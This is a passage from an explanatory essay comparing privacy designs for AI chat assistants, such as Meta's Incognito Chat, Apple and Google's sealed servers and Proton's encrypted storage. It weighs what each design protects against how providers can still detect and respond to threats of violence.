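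Users also have to trust several companies. Meta's white paper treats collusion with its hardware vendors as out of scope, and says that the NVIDIA chips running the model don't encrypt their own memory or the links between them. An attacker would probably need physical access to the machines to exploit this. Meta keeps the models and their instructions private, so outsiders can tell when these change but not what is in them. Meta also writes the app that performs the checks, and an update could in principle remove the checks.

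### Encrypted storage with the user's keys

A third design leaves the model on an ordinary server and protects only the saved conversation:

1. The user's device creates a key for decrypting her chats, which the provider never gets in usable form.
2. The provider's server reads her message and answers it, as with an ordinary chatbot.
3. The system encrypts the conversation so that only her key can open it, and discards the readable copy.
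4. When she reopens the chat, her device downloads and decrypts it.

A hacker who steals the database or a lawyer who subpoenas last year's chats gets only encrypted text. But the provider still has the readable message while the model is answering, and only its own promise stops it from making a copy.

Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss email company Proton, works this way. *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* (Goodin, 2026) compares it with Confer, an assistant by the engineer behind the messaging app Signal. A commenter in a forum thread about the article objected that Proton can access the text before encrypting it, because Lumo didn't use sealed hardware. This is just a forum comment, but it correctly describes the weakness of any system that encrypts only stored conversations.

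Confer adds sealed hardware, so its operator shouldn't be able to read the message at either stage. Its software is open source, so outsiders can inspect more of its system than of Meta's. Users must still trust the hardware makers and the device that holds their keys.

### How the private systems compare with ordinary assistants

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out rules similar to Meta's for the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. The servers may use personal data only to answer the request and may not keep it afterwards, and not even Apple's staff may see it. Apple at first used only its own chips and data centers, so users had to trust fewer companies.

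In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, using hardware from NVIDIA, Intel and Google. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still controls the software and keeps a permanent register of the machines. It requires proofs that depend on at least two independent vendors for parts that could leak data if tampered with. Apple promises to publish all the programs for inspection, though it planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

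Google has its own version, Private AI Compute. *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that the security firm NCC Group reviewed the system in 2025 and found that the timing of traffic through the relay could "unmask" users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because so many people use the system at once. Google's *Private AI Compute* gives examples from its Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings. Someone who confides in the ordinary Gemini app doesn't get this protection.

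Sealed hardware can now run more than very small models. WhatsApp's earlier private features used compact models, but Incognito Chat launched with Spark, which Meta had released a month before, according to Quartz (2026). Apple built its newest models with technology from Google's Gemini. These systems still offer less than the leading assistants in other ways. Incognito Chat handled only text at launch, and a server that keeps no data can't carry information from one conversation to the next unless the user's device stores it and sends it again.

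Confer shows what privacy may cost when the user pays for it directly. Its free plan allowed 20 messages a day with a basic model, and full access cost about $35 a month, according to a post in the forum thread *Confer*. ChatGPT's Go plan costs $8 and carries ads. Meta, in contrast, gives up information it could otherwise use to sell ads, which is why the International Center for Law & Economics' *The Blind Spot Is the Point* takes the announcement seriously.

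### Which flows each design closes

The table assumes that each system works as its designers intend.

| Flow | Model on the device | Sealed server | Encrypted storage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the chat | Closed | Closed | Closed for saved chats; possible while the server answers |
| Choosing ads from the chat | Closed to the provider | Closed, except that search queries leave the seal | Closed for saved chats; possible while the server answers |
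| Human review | Closed | Closed | Closed for saved chats; possible while the server answers |
| Court order to the provider | No chat to hand over | No chat to hand over, but perhaps logs or search queries | Only scrambled text, unless the provider kept a readable copy |
| Seized phone | Open | Open if the phone keeps a copy | Open if the phone can decrypt the chats |

The entries on court orders follow from the International Center for Law & Economics' point that a provider generally can't be ordered to produce what it can't access. This protection needs no new legal privilege, and it applies to police warrants as well as subpoenas. But the Center warns that a company could weaken its system later, for business reasons or under government pressure. Remote attestation would give researchers at least a chance of noticing the change.

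Incognito chats disappear from the phone when the user leaves the session, according to MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026). That would help the mother if her former husband later opened the tablet they once shared, but not if she had taken a screenshot of the advice. If she already expected a custody case, letting the messages disappear might breach her duty to keep relevant records. WhatsApp also lets users export a report of what their phones sent and which software received it. The report helps them verify Meta's claims, but it can leave another copy that someone could find.

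These protections depend on which mode the mother uses. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026) points out that Incognito Chat conversations can't feed Meta's ad targeting if the system works. But Meta uses ordinary chats with the same assistant to choose ads, so she would have to choose the private mode before she starts typing, as with other providers' temporary chats. A sealed server also can't stop a tracker on a chatbot's website from reading the page in her browser after her device has decrypted it.

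### Safety review when nobody can read

If Jesse Van Rootselaar had used a sealed assistant that reported nothing, the provider could not have detected her account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, banned it or considered calling the police. Afterwards, it would have had no logs to give her victims' families. But OpenAI's staff did read her conversations and still didn't alert the police in time, so a seal would have removed only a chance to prevent the killings.

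The abstract of Christakis and Swire's paper on the Cross-Border Data Forum website summarizes the problem as "cannot read, cannot moderate". It adds "no knowledge, no liability", a legal consequence that gives companies a selfish reason to adopt the design. If providers had to report threats only after a human reviewer found them, a provider with no reviewers would never have to report any.

#### Checks that stay inside

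The provider can still put automatic checks inside the sealed system. Incognito Chat steers users towards helpful information and refuses harmful requests. ClawdBytes' *Meta launches WhatsApp incognito mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (2026) quotes WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, as saying that Incognito Chat may "eventually even just stop interacting with the user completely". Meta designed the system so that its staff can't learn what a classifier decided, even from the amount of traffic between the machines. Under contextual integrity, such a check adds no new recipient, because its result only changes the reply.

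These checks address the strongest reason for scanning conversations, that an assistant might help someone carry out an attack. They may also be enough when there is only time for a reply. If the mother is about to drive after drinking, for example, a sealed assistant can urge her not to, just as an ordinary one can.

Checks on a sealed server work less well against a danger that grows over months. A server that doesn't store conversations can't compare this week's with last month's, and ending a chat doesn't warn the person in danger. Checks on a user's own device can use her past conversations, but a determined user can remove them if she controls the software, or switch to a model that has none. A sealed server is therefore the better place for a rule against helping with violence.

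Outsiders also have no easy way to tell whether the checks work. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, worries about a lack of accountability for what the assistant tells people. A user who got dangerous advice in a chat that disappeared would have no evidence against the company. Encrypted storage would solve part of this, since the user could decrypt the conversation and show it to a court. Researchers could also test the assistant with invented disclosures. The provider could publish how often the assistant refuses or offers a crisis line, in totals too large to reveal anyone's chat.

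#### Checks that report to the provider

A provider could go further and have the sealed software send it any conversation that looks like a serious threat. One objection is that this reopens the flow the seal was meant to close. A supporter could reply that the detector in the earlier example of 100 million users would leave 99.9% of harmless users' chats unread.

But the other 0.1% is about 100,000 people, probably including some who most need a private place to talk. Human reviewers could dismiss most of the false alarms before anyone called the police, but only by reading the conversations. The software could reduce the intrusion by releasing a few relevant messages instead of the whole chat, but reviewers might then misunderstand them.

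Once a reporting channel existed, a government could demand that it cover drugs, immigration or abortion as well as murder, and the company could no longer answer that its system has no way to report anyone. The public log would be a weak safeguard in Meta's case because the models are private. Researchers might see that Meta had replaced a classifier, but not that the new one was designed to detect something else.

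For suicide risk, a less intrusive option is for the user's own phone to alert a trusted contact, like those users can nominate in ChatGPT, without involving the provider. This wouldn't stop someone planning to kill others, because they have no reason to nominate anyone.

*Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, a commentary on the launch, defends Meta's decision to do without human review. For intimate disclosures by adults, doing without it is the better choice as long as the built-in checks can refuse help with violence. A phone company doesn't listen to every call for threats, and someone planning an attack can already run a model at home that no provider sees. The case is weaker for teenagers. Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT she was a minor. A provider that can't read the chats depends on age checks to keep children out of the private mode, or on a parent to notice what its staff can't see.
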